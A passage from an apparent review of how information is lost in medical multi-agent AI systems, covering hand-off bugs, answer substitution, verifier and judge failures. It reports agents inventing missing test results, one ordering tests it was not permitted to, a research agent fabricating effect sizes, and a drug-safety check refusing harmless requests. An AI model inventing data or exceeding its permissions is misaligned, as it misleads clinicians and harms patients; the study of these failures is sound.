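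During development, Cruz and Rey-Blanco added a safety reviewer after the intake agent. The reviewer's output replaced the case file in the next agent's input instead of being added to it, so the next agent received comments on the case without the file itself. The score fell in a trial on 50 cases, but the paper does not say by how much. It puts the random error at that sample size at about seven points either way, so the score alone may prove little. The overwriting can still be confirmed from the next agent's input, where the case file is missing.

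Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that every evaluation up to version 1.0.41 reached only the intake agent, which answered the questions by itself, and that the router, synthesis agent and verification agent never ran. They also credit the specialty router with a gain of 3.1 points during this period, which is hard to explain if the router was not running. They do not say which version contained the safety reviewer or how they tested it. When they first evaluated the complete system, it scored 0.677 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, almost the same as the 0.674 for version 1.0.41.

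They list other designs that failed:

| Change | Reported effect on the score | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the drug-safety check on every type of task | −13.8 points (50 cases) | The system refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs |
| Give a specialist reasoning agent a new output format | −18 points on adversarial cases | The format suppressed refusals of misleading requests |
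| Force the drug-safety tool to run first | A fall of unstated size | It used up effort meant for gathering evidence |
| Apply a two-section template to short requests | −2.5 or −2.7 points, depending on the grader (525 cases) | The rule also applied to questions that did not suit it |
| Use a newer reasoning model without other changes | −1.65 or −1.57 points (525 cases) | The prompts suited the older model |

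The template had appeared to give a 3.4-point improvement in a trial on 50 cases. In another test, a stronger model used as the verification agent hedged where the criteria required a definite recommendation. Most of these problems are not hand-off faults, but they show how changing one agent can affect the whole system in ways its developers did not expect.

The last failure in the table reversed once the developers fixed a separate hand-off between the test software and the system. The software had sent only the user's latest message, which in 115 of the 525 cases depended on an earlier one. For example, a user might ask what the FODMAP diet is (it restricts certain carbohydrates) and then ask for a table of permitted foods. The system would receive the request for a table without the name of the diet. The developers estimated that sending the whole conversation raised the overall score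 by about six points, more than almost any change they made to the agents.

### Specialists that never ran

Information can also be lost when an orchestrator fails to call another agent. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for red flags, signs that a headache may have a dangerous cause. Seven specialist agents each check for one red flag. An orchestrator reads the case and returns a list of the specialists to call, with a short reason and quotations from the patient's notes.

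In the paper's example, the notes contain signs of meningismus (irritation of the membranes around the brain) and of temporal arteritis (an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness). The orchestrator recognises both and selects a specialist agent for each, but only the call to the meningismus agent goes through, so the temporal arteritis agent returns nothing. The system reports only the red flags that its specialist agents find, so without a correction the result would look the same as if the agent had checked for temporal arteritis and ruled it out.

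The researchers therefore added ordinary code, which they call a manual fan-out function. After the specialists reply, this function checks for any that should have run but did not, and calls them directly. The system also keeps lists of pending and completed calls, recovers routing decisions from badly formatted output, prevents one failed agent from stopping the others, and logs each case.

It is unclear how much the fan-out function can catch. In one description, it calls the agents that the orchestrator chose but failed to reach. In another, it determines from the case which agents should have run. If the first is right, the function cannot help when the orchestrator leaves a specialist off the list. That may have happened in one published example, a man with a fungal infection whose correct labels were systemic illness and meningismus. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system returned only systemic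 illness. Wu and colleagues write that the model failed to recognise the meningismus, but the output contains no reply from the meningismus agent, so that agent may never have received the case.

They tested the system on 90 published cases, using five open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, and reported the results in June 2026. With guideline criteria in the prompts, average recall, the share of a case's red flags that the system found, ranged from 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.80 for Qwen-30b. They do not report how often the orchestrator skipped a call or how the system performed without the fan-out function, so we cannot tell how many of the missed red flags came from skipped calls and how many from specialists who read the case and got it wrong. They blame the skipped calls mainly on the models' small size, which is plausible, but they did not test a large model.

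### Answers that the next program cannot read

Agents often communicate through a program that expects a fixed format, and a correct answer in the wrong format may be lost. In *MedMASLab*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of multi-agent designs on the same models and test sets. In one design, Reconcile, agents discuss a question over several rounds and vote. After each round, a program must extract every agent's answer to count the votes. The results depended heavily on which version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from 2025, was used for the agents.

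| Model size and test set | Right | Wrong | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, MedQA | 10.5% | 14.1% | 75.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, MedQA | 52.9% | 46.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, PubMedQA | 3.0% | 13.0% | 84.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, PubMedQA | 70.8% | 29.2% | 0.0% |

On MedQA, the smaller model was right in about 43% of the cases without a format error, compared with 53% for the larger one. Format errors therefore caused most of its fall in accuracy to 10.5%, unless the cases without them were easier questions. On PubMedQA, it was right in only 19% of the cases without a format error, so formatting was not its only problem.

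Qian and colleagues conclude that failures in multi-agent systems come mainly from communication breakdowns and less from a lack of medical knowledge. Their figures support this only for the smaller model. With the larger model, nearly all failures on MedQA were wrong answers that the program could read.

A discussion can also run out of rounds before it produces an answer. Qian and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a design that imitates a hospital team meeting, on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model from 2024. The system reached the round limit on 14.0% of MedQA questions and gave a wrong answer on another 41.9%. One of the unfinished questions described an infant with signs of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that a special diet can control. The system returned "Max rounds reached. Proceeding with latest hypothesis." but gave no hypothesis. With the same LLaVA model, another design called MDAgents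 used about 150,000 tokens per MedQA question because its agents failed to agree or to stop. That was nearly a hundred times as many as it used with Qwen2.5-VL-7B or GPT-4o-mini.

The extreme figures all come from small models, and Qian and colleagues give no comparable breakdown for models above 7 billion parameters. Stronger models still make formatting errors, though apparently far fewer. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that models often wrapped their output in code formatting despite explicit instructions not to. The program could not read the router's decision in that form, so it silently sent the case to a default route. In their worst run, 20 of 525 responses (3.8%) were empty, which fell to one after they added code to strip the formatting and retry blank outputs.

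Information can also be lost because of how the receiving program reads an answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B playing the agents, MDTeamGPT's accuracy on PubMedQA was 79.4% when a language model judged the final answers, but 0.4% when a program searched them for set text patterns. An agent that relied on such a program for its input would have lost nearly all the correct answers.

### Language-model faults and software faults

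Even if every language model did its own job perfectly, the safety reviewer's output would still replace the case file, and the test software would still drop the earlier messages. Both are ordinary software faults that happen whenever the same code runs. A developer can catch them without any medical knowledge by checking that the next agent's input still contains the case file and the full conversation.

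The language model weakened the constraints when it wrote the hand-offs, and the software delivered each hand-off exactly as written. This kind of fault varies between models and between runs, so one successful test is weak evidence that a system is free of it.

The peanut allergy case belongs partly to each group. The model left out the relevant words, but the developers decided to give the reconciliation agent only the remaining text. If the agent had also received the patient's original message, it would at least have had the information needed to find the conflict.

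Skipped calls, unreadable answers and endless discussions usually begin with a model's mistake. They become dangerous when the software treats a missing result as an ordinary one. For example, it counts a specialist that never ran as a negative finding, takes the default route when a routing decision is unreadable, or returns a notice about the round limit in place of a diagnosis. The usual remedies, long used for lost messages in networks, are to check for every expected reply, retry the missing ones and report an error if they still do not arrive. A fixed message format makes these checks easier, although it cannot show that the contents are true. Reporting an error is also safer than leaving a blank, because an agent may fill a gap in its input with invented data.

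## How a receiving agent responds to wrong or incomplete input

In the cystitis case, the reasoning agent may copy another agent's draft recommendation of nitrofurantoin even when the full record, including the eGFR of 28, gives it enough information to reject the draft. If the record lacks the eGFR, the agent may make one up. Most of the evidence on copying comes from outside medicine, but the main study of agents making up missing information used hospital cases.

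### Copying a wrong answer

In *answer substitution*, an agent that would have answered correctly alone adopts the specific wrong answer in a message it receives. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how often this happens with pairs of models. In each pair, the sender wrote its reasoning and a draft answer, and the receiver read both and gave the final answer. GPT-4o-mini was the sender in the main experiments, and five models were each tested as the receiver.

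The 750 tasks came from five non-medical test sets. BIRD covers writing database queries, DROP covers reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA cover questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. The researchers ran the models in September 2026. They gave each receiver the same evidence whether or not they showed it the message. The evidence was sufficient to answer the questions, so poor retrieval could not explain a mistake. In a third condition, a separate model rewrote the message to reverse its conclusion.

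The value of a message is

$$\tau = \text{accuracy with the message} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

On BIRD, the message raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 4.7% to 31.3% when the model had no evidence of its own, but only from 38.7% to 40.0% when it had evidence. Across all receivers and test sets, the message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points when the receiver had evidence, which is indistinguishable from zero.

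That average combines gains on questions the receivers would have missed with losses on questions they would have got right. The receivers answered 2,667 questions correctly in at least two of three attempts without the message, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with it. Every receiver had its highest loss rate on BIRD, where 61% of the drafts were wrong.

| Receiver on BIRD, with evidence | Correct alone (of 150) | Lost after the message | Overall message value |
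|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 12 (20.7%) | +1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 | 18 (25.7%) | −4.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 24 (32.0%) | −12.0 points |
| GLM-5 | 87 | 23 (26.4%) | −12.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96 | 16 (16.7%) | −4.7 points |

Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 would have done clearly better on BIRD without seeing the drafts. A capable agent can therefore lose accuracy by reviewing a weaker agent's work.

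The loss rates include questions on which the draft was right, so they understate the risk from a wrong draft. On its own, GPT-4o-mini could solve 17 of the 92 BIRD questions that came with a wrong draft, but it got 11 of those 17 wrong after reading the draft.

Gong and colleagues audited 82 lost answers and found that the receiver had adopted the sender's exact error in 77 of them (94%). The audit covered four receivers on HotpotQA and one on LBMusique. It included no BIRD queries, so the 94% may not apply to BIRD, the test set with the highest loss rates.

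Reversing the message's conclusion gave stronger evidence that the receivers followed it. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on HotpotQA, with the evidence unchanged throughout:

| Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100 questions) | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct (100 questions) | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

Receiving agents sometimes adopted a wrong answer even when the reasoning in the message still supported the correct one. The researchers took messages with correct answers and changed only the answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 LBMusique questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions, while Kimi K2.6 did so on 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On BIRD, the edit changed one answer in 113 across three receivers.

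Gong and colleagues found that having models reason step by step did not reliably prevent substitution. They examined 60 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence and then followed the sender. One question asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football, and the passages gave a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. DeepSeek chose 2010 when it worked alone, but after reading a draft that gave 2005, it quoted only the league match. A reasoning agent could overlook a patient's latest blood result in the same way, although nobody has run this experiment on medical records.

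### Source label, order and second attempts

To test whether receivers defer to a sender because the prompt calls it a teammate, the researchers gave them the same wrong HotpotQA messages under different labels. The label made little difference for GPT-4o-mini, which lost 17 of 64 correct answers when the message came from "a teammate", 16 when it came from "an unverified tool", and 18 when it had no stated source. It lost 16 even when the prompt said that the evidence took precedence over the draft. It lost only one when the message was hidden. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar pattern at lower rates, and Kimi K2.6 changed too few answers for a firm comparison.

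Models still sometimes say they accepted a wrong answer out of deference to the sender. In one case, DeepSeek noted that the sender "oddly picks" the wrong film director, then chose the same director "for consistency" with its teammate. The label made little difference to the results, so this explanation is not reliable evidence of why the model repeated the error.

A wrong message still did harm when receivers answered from the evidence first and saw the message afterwards, so order did not explain the effect either. This matters for systems that have an agent commit to an answer before it reads any others, to protect its judgement.

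A model can also change its answer by chance when it sees a question a second time. To account for this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini two attempts at 400 HotpotQA questions, with or without the sender's message on the second attempt. When the sender was wrong, the model answered 34 questions correctly only without the message and five correctly only with it. The two counts should have been about equal if second attempts alone had caused the changes.

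### When removing a message helps

Messages have almost no value on average to a receiver with good evidence, but removing them all would have lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 1.3 points on BIRD, 7.7 on LBMusique and 21.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, because this removes correct messages as well as wrong ones.

A wrong message can also contain useful work. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on LBMusique, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the 69 it could not. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning.

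The alternative is to remove only the messages that an error detector flags. Let $p$ be the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. If removing a wrong message gains $b$ points on average and removing a correct one loses $c$, the detector helps when

$$pb - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

On BIRD, $b$ was 10.9 and $c$ was 20.7, so the break-even precision is $20.7/(10.9+20.7)$, or 66%. If fewer than about two in three flagged messages are wrong, the detector does more harm than good. Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector, with these results for GPT-4o-mini as the receiver:

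| Test set | Gain per wrong message removed | Loss per correct message removed | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 92% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| LBMusique | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | 81% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

The LBMusique loss and break-even figure follow from the published averages. The changes in accuracy are uncertain because the detector flagged only 20 to 61 messages per test set, but all three are in the direction the formula predicts. Precision was lowest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where only 13% of the sender's answers were wrong, and 13 of the 20 messages the detector flagged there were correct. So as a sender improves, a detector has to be more accurate to be worth using. The detector also found only 61% of the wrong messages on BIRD and 43% on LBMusique.

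The break-even figures may be too high for other systems. As the sender, GPT-4o-mini answered 87% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, but as the receiver, with the message hidden, it scored 52%. The receiver had instructions to extract an answer, and the reasoning and draft fields in its prompt contained "N/A". A receiver instructed to work out the answer from scratch would probably lose less accuracy when a correct message was missing.

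### False passages and simple warnings

A false claim can reach an agent in a retrieved passage as well as in another agent's answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, June 2026) studies systems in which no agent tries to deceive the others but some have read something false. It reports tests of Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on commonsense, factual and moral questions, none of them medical. Llama-3.3 wrote the false passages, each supporting a wrong answer to a particular question.

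A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages and filler text usually lowered it by at most 6 points, so extra text alone accounts for little of the loss. The style of the passage, such as satire or propaganda, made little difference.

Becker and colleagues then ran discussions among three agents, some or all of which had read a false passage. The baseline was a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but never saw one another's answers. With one misinformed agent, discussion was no better than this vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The group often reached the right answer because the other two agents outnumbered the misinformed one. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion beat the baseline by up to 24 points, though not for every model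 and task.

Agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent adopted its false answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's answer. The misinformed agents did more harm because they disagreed more often, and because other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last. These discussions used only passages that two model judges had confirmed as misleading, so the losses are larger than an average false passage would cause.

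Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. The warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage before voting, and did not significantly lower it when the passage was true. A verification agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy.

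In Gong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, general warnings did little. The difference probably comes from the evidence the agents had. Becker's agents had only the passage, so a warning could prompt them to rely on what they had learned in training. Gong's receivers already had the right evidence and often cited it before following the sender. Telling them exactly which claim in the draft conflicted with which piece of evidence helped more than a general warning, but pointing to an invented conflict did not help.

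### Inventing missing results

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of incomplete input in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

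A gathering agent requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans, and a retriever returned the results from the record. An interpretation agent labelled each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and a diagnosis agent ranked the possible conditions. The researchers first had eight models each do the whole job alone on 1,190 cases. They then combined the best model for each task into one system, called Best of Breed, and tested it on another 1,190 cases against the eight single models and 25 other multi-agent systems.

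| | Best component for each task | Best multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering agent | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Interpretation agent | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Diagnosis agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Gathering stopped too early | 84 cases (7.06%) | 23 cases (1.93%) |
| Unauthorised test orders | 165 cases (13.87%) | 9 cases (0.76%) |
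| Invented test results | 165 cases (13.87%) | 5 cases (0.42%) |

The best-component system also did worse than seven of the eight single models. It beat only o3-mini, which ordered almost no tests when it worked alone.

The results were missing because the gathering agent had never requested them, not because of a poor summary, since each agent received the complete conversation so far. The diagnosis agent was not allowed to order tests, but in 165 cases it tried to, and then made up results. Requesting a missing scan is sensible, and it might have led to a real result if the system could have passed the request back to the gathering agent, but in this design control could not return to that agent once it had finished.

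Missing information does not explain all the invented results. The diagnosis agent invented results in 165 cases, but the researchers found insufficient information gathering in only 84, so at least 81 of the cases with invented results were not among them. Either the researchers' test for insufficient gathering was too lenient, or the agent also invented results when it had enough information. Invented results also do not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Of the 174 cases that only the better system diagnosed correctly, 81 involved invented results, 63 insufficient information gathering, and 30 something else.

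### Were the agents incompatible?

Bedi and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to incompatibility between models from different families. They suggest that these models format and process information differently, so details get lost or misread when one passes work to another. But their scores are stronger evidence that the choice of gathering agent was the cause.

To choose the test-ordering agent, the researchers divided each candidate's coverage, the share of guideline-recommended examinations and tests it requested, by the number of tests it ordered. This score favors agents that order few tests, so the researchers required coverage above 0.5 to exclude those that ordered too few. GPT-4o had coverage of 0.64 when they chose it but only 0.46 in the finished system, which was below the limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash had coverage of 0.71 in the best multi-agent system.

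All seven systems in which GPT-4o gathered the information scored between 67.4% and 71.9%. One of them used GPT-4o for every role and scored 71.0%, so mixing model families cannot explain its score. Switching the gathering agent to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while GPT-4o still interpreted and diagnosed, raised accuracy to 77.3%.

The choice of diagnosis agent mattered less. When Gemini 2.0 Flash handled gathering and interpretation, accuracy was 77.4% with GPT-4o as the diagnosis agent and 75.9% with Gemini. If the losses from using GPT-4o to gather and Gemini to diagnose add up, a system that does both should score about 69.6%. The best-component system, which does both, scored 67.7%. The difference of about two points is within random error for this number of cases, so there is little sign that incompatibility between the agents lowered accuracy further.

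The direct comparison of model families is also weak. Median accuracy was 71.2% for the six systems with three different models, 74.7% for those with two and 74.3% for those with one. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the six systems with three models also used GPT-4o to gather information, compared with two of the twelve with two models. The researchers excluded a system made entirely of DeepSeek-R1 from the single-model figure as an outlier, although it had the lowest score of all, 54%.

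The headline gap of almost ten points is between the best-component system and the highest scorer among many others, chosen after the results were known. The gap is about 5.5 points when measured against the median of the other 25 multi-agent systems, which was 73.2%. *Beyond autonomy*, an article in a radiology journal, describes the best-component system as having "catastrophically failed". That is too strong for the accuracy result, although invented findings in almost 14% of cases would be unacceptable in a hospital.

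The study still supports the narrower but useful finding that scores for separate tasks did not predict how well the combined system diagnosed patients, partly because one of the scores rewarded ordering fewer tests. It tested one system on four conditions at one hospital, with models that are now old.

### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison directly. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), the closest parallel, is not medical. It found that individual models' ability did not reliably predict how well a combination of them would perform, especially on multi-step tasks.

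A medical study with newer models gives some evidence that mixing model families is not a problem in general. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three "doctor" agents. One panel combined o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others each used three copies of one of these models. On rare diseases, the mixed panel's first diagnosis was right in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best single-vendor panel. On 165 complex case reports, the figures were 36.4% and 35.8%, a difference of one case. But every agent on a panel saw the whole case and none depended on another to gather the facts, so the study does not test the kind of hand-off that went wrong in the Stanford system.

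*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), released in November, makes a larger test possible. It includes 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions, in which an agent must request the history, examination findings and test results before making a diagnosis. Researchers could use it to vary the gathering agent and the model families separately.

Newer models still sometimes invent missing data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on MiniMax-M3, that was combining results from several published trials. A tool reported that the figures from one source were in images it could not read. The agent then filled in averages from assumed starting values and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals, which made the invented numbers look precise. It did call this step a "reconstruction". Such inventions were rare in the study.

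However, agents do not always invent more when information is missing. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested medical agents with some of the information withheld. For one model, the rate of invented numbers fell from 0.16 to 0.12, but a measure of how often hallucinations persisted rose from 0.24 to 0.41. The missing information seems to have made that model's existing errors harder to correct.

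## Why verification agents miss errors

A verification agent could in principle catch the copied answers and invented results described above, but much depends on what it checks. It can check whether an answer is self-consistent, whether the supplied evidence supports it, or whether it is right for the patient. The nitrofurantoin recommendation was self-consistent and matched the retrieved guideline, but it was wrong for a woman with an eGFR of 28.

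An agent can judge whether an answer is consistent from the answer alone, but it also needs the retrieved passages to judge whether the answer is supported. Judging whether a treatment suits the patient requires every fact in the record that could change the decision.

### Planted errors in patient-record tasks

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much a verifier's access to evidence matters. The study used MedAgentBench, in which agents look up results and place orders in a simulated record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted, and made 416 copies with one clinical error each. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as fields in a different order. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then acted as judges and flagged runs as unsafe.

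A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so the main measure was

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

A score of 0 means that the judge cannot tell faulty runs from correct ones, and 1 means that it always can. These are the averages when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, error left the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
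|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. They did no better when the error had changed the answer, presumably because a wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that cannot see the record. Showing them the record's responses made a large difference. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps the judges followed the reasoning instead of the record, as the receiving agents did in Gong and colleagues' experiments, but Ghafouri did not test this. The harmless edits had little effect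 on the verdicts.

The next table shows how often the judges caught each planted error when they saw the full run. It also includes results for a rule-based checker, which compares a run with the whole patient record, and for the benchmark's grader.

| Planted error | Number | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
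| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a test result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
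| All | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% | 91% |

False alarms occur in correct runs, so they can't be broken down by error type. They ranged from 1% of correct runs for gpt-oss 20B to 14% for gpt-oss 120B, which also caught the most errors. Even a low rate can make most warnings false when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained an error, about three in four warnings from the best judge would be false.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, although the judges could see the correct value in the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run as safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Better evidence alone would not have helped those judges, because they had already found the error and did not treat it as a reason to reject the run.

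Medical training didn't help. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B and the other four judges missed none. A stronger general model doesn't necessarily check better either. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that theirs hedged too much.

The benchmark's grader has the best total, but it relies on reference answers, which do not exist for a real patient's question. It also accepted all 38 runs modified to skip a laboratory check, because the final order was still right. The grader missed skipped checks in unmodified runs too. Among 587 that it accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that justified this.

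The checker and the majority of judges together caught 97% of the errors, each doing well where the other was weak. For every type except misreported values, at least one of the two caught all the errors, so the errors both missed must all have been misreported values. But the result probably overstates how well the checker works. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if the checker had passed it, so the checker could not raise a false alarm. The same person also wrote the rules and chose the errors, whereas a hospital's agents would make mistakes that nobody had written a rule for.

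### Facts that are missing from a text

Judges caught nearly all the skipped laboratory checks, but they do much worse when a fact is missing from a written note. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested judges on notes from medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). They removed one fact from the note in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202. Each judge read the note and the consultation transcript.

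In one study, a GPT-family model rated faulty notes and their correct versions under eight different prompts. It rated the faulty note worse in 79% to 94% of pairs when the note contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%. Asking the model to check for completeness helped a little. A Gemini-family model had the same weakness.

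The judges missed these errors even though they had the transcript. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because an omission leaves no text to compare with the source. This might also explain why judges did better with skipped laboratory checks. The order was still in the log, and a judge could tell from it which test should have come first.

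A more specific task caught some of the omissions that had been missed. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. When it did both steps in a single call, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring prompt. It still missed most omissions, and it may do less well on new notes because the researchers chose its threshold after seeing the data. In the cystitis case, a check like this would have to compare the intake summary with the record, and it would catch the missing eGFR only if the model listed the eGFR among the facts in the record.

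### A verifier that runs its own searches

Most verification agents work from the text they receive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that can look things up. They call it Med-TIV and published it in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. The verifier receives a medical question and another model's full reasoning, and goes through the reasoning step by step.
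2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query.
3. A search engine returns the three closest passages from about 24 million excerpts of PubMed abstracts and textbooks.
4. The verifier reads the passages and either searches again or stops.
5. It returns 1 if it finds no error in the reasoning and 0 if it finds at least one.

The training rewarded correct verdicts in the required format. It did not directly reward good searches.

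In one example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after chemotherapy, and the question asks how the responsible drug works. The first model blamed taxanes, which can damage hearing, and chose their mechanism. Before searching, the verifier noted that the usual drug for this cancer is cisplatin. It then searched for cisplatin's side effects, and the passages it found confirmed that they include hearing damage. The verifier rejected the first model's reasoning because cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA.

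Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer each MedQA question 32 times, discarded the answers that the verifier rejected, and took the most common of the rest. Accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for a plain majority vote and 61.0% for a single answer. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, using the verifier raised accuracy by only 0.7 points over the plain vote, from 75.3% to 76.0%.

Searching accounted for little of this gain. In a separate comparison, a trained verifier that only read the reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. AlphaMed-7B, a medical model, rose from 71.0% to 76.1% with the verifier alone and to 77.1% with search. Search therefore added about one point for each model, or about a dozen MedQA questions. Med-TIV searches only the literature, not the patient's record, so it could find the kidney limit for nitrofurantoin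 but not this woman's eGFR.

### Two detectors and an arbiter

A developer can also add more checkers. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to find and correct errors in clinical notes. (MedGuard is a different system.) Two detection agents with different prompts decide separately whether a note contains an error. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a third agent, the arbiter, reads their reasoning and confidence scores and decides. Two more agents and another arbiter then locate the faulty sentence in the same way, and a single agent rewrites it.

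Ma and colleagues tested the system in June 2026 on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts that each contain one error or none. Detection accuracy rose for all six models they tried. It went from 53.9% to 69.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69.6% to 77.0% for Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, but only from 58.3% to 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy in locating the faulty sentence rose more, from 31.8% to 71.6% for Doubao. Two doctors who rated a small sample of corrections preferred those from the full system.

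The ablations suggest that much of the gain in detection did not come from second opinions. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Agents | Detection accuracy | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| One for detection and localisation, one for correction | 68.8% | 48.4% |
| One for each task | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Three for detection, three for localisation, one for correction | 71.3% | 60.9% |

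Moving correction to a separate agent raised detection by almost ten points, before any agent had another to disagree with. The further rise to 71.3% is hard to distinguish from chance. In another ablation, Ma and colleagues changed only the localisation arbiter's input. This cannot affect detection, which comes first, yet detection accuracy still varied between 68.2% and 71.3%. The extra agents seemed to help with localisation. A second correction agent, which revised the first one's work, made the corrections worse, lowering their ROUGE-1 score from 0.537 to 0.367.

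The two detectors often made the same mistake. With Doubao, they agreed on 818 of 925 notes, and 160 of those shared verdicts (19.6%) were wrong. These 160 errors made up about three-quarters of all the wrong verdicts, and the arbiter never saw the notes involved. With GPT-4o-mini, 30.8% of the shared verdicts were wrong.

On the notes it did see, the arbiter did no better than chance. It was right on 50 of Doubao's 107 disagreements (47%) and on 97 of GPT-4o-mini's 200 (48.5%). When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so picking between them at random would be right about half the time. Ma and colleagues nonetheless take the arbiter's results as a sign that the agents partly complement each other.

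### When checkers share their misses

Suppose a system produces 100 wrong answers and a checker misses 20 of them. A second checker also misses 20 of the 100. If its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, it will miss about a fifth of those 20, so only 4 errors get past both. If it misses 16 of the same 20, then 16 get past both, and the second check has caught 4 errors instead of 16. In general,

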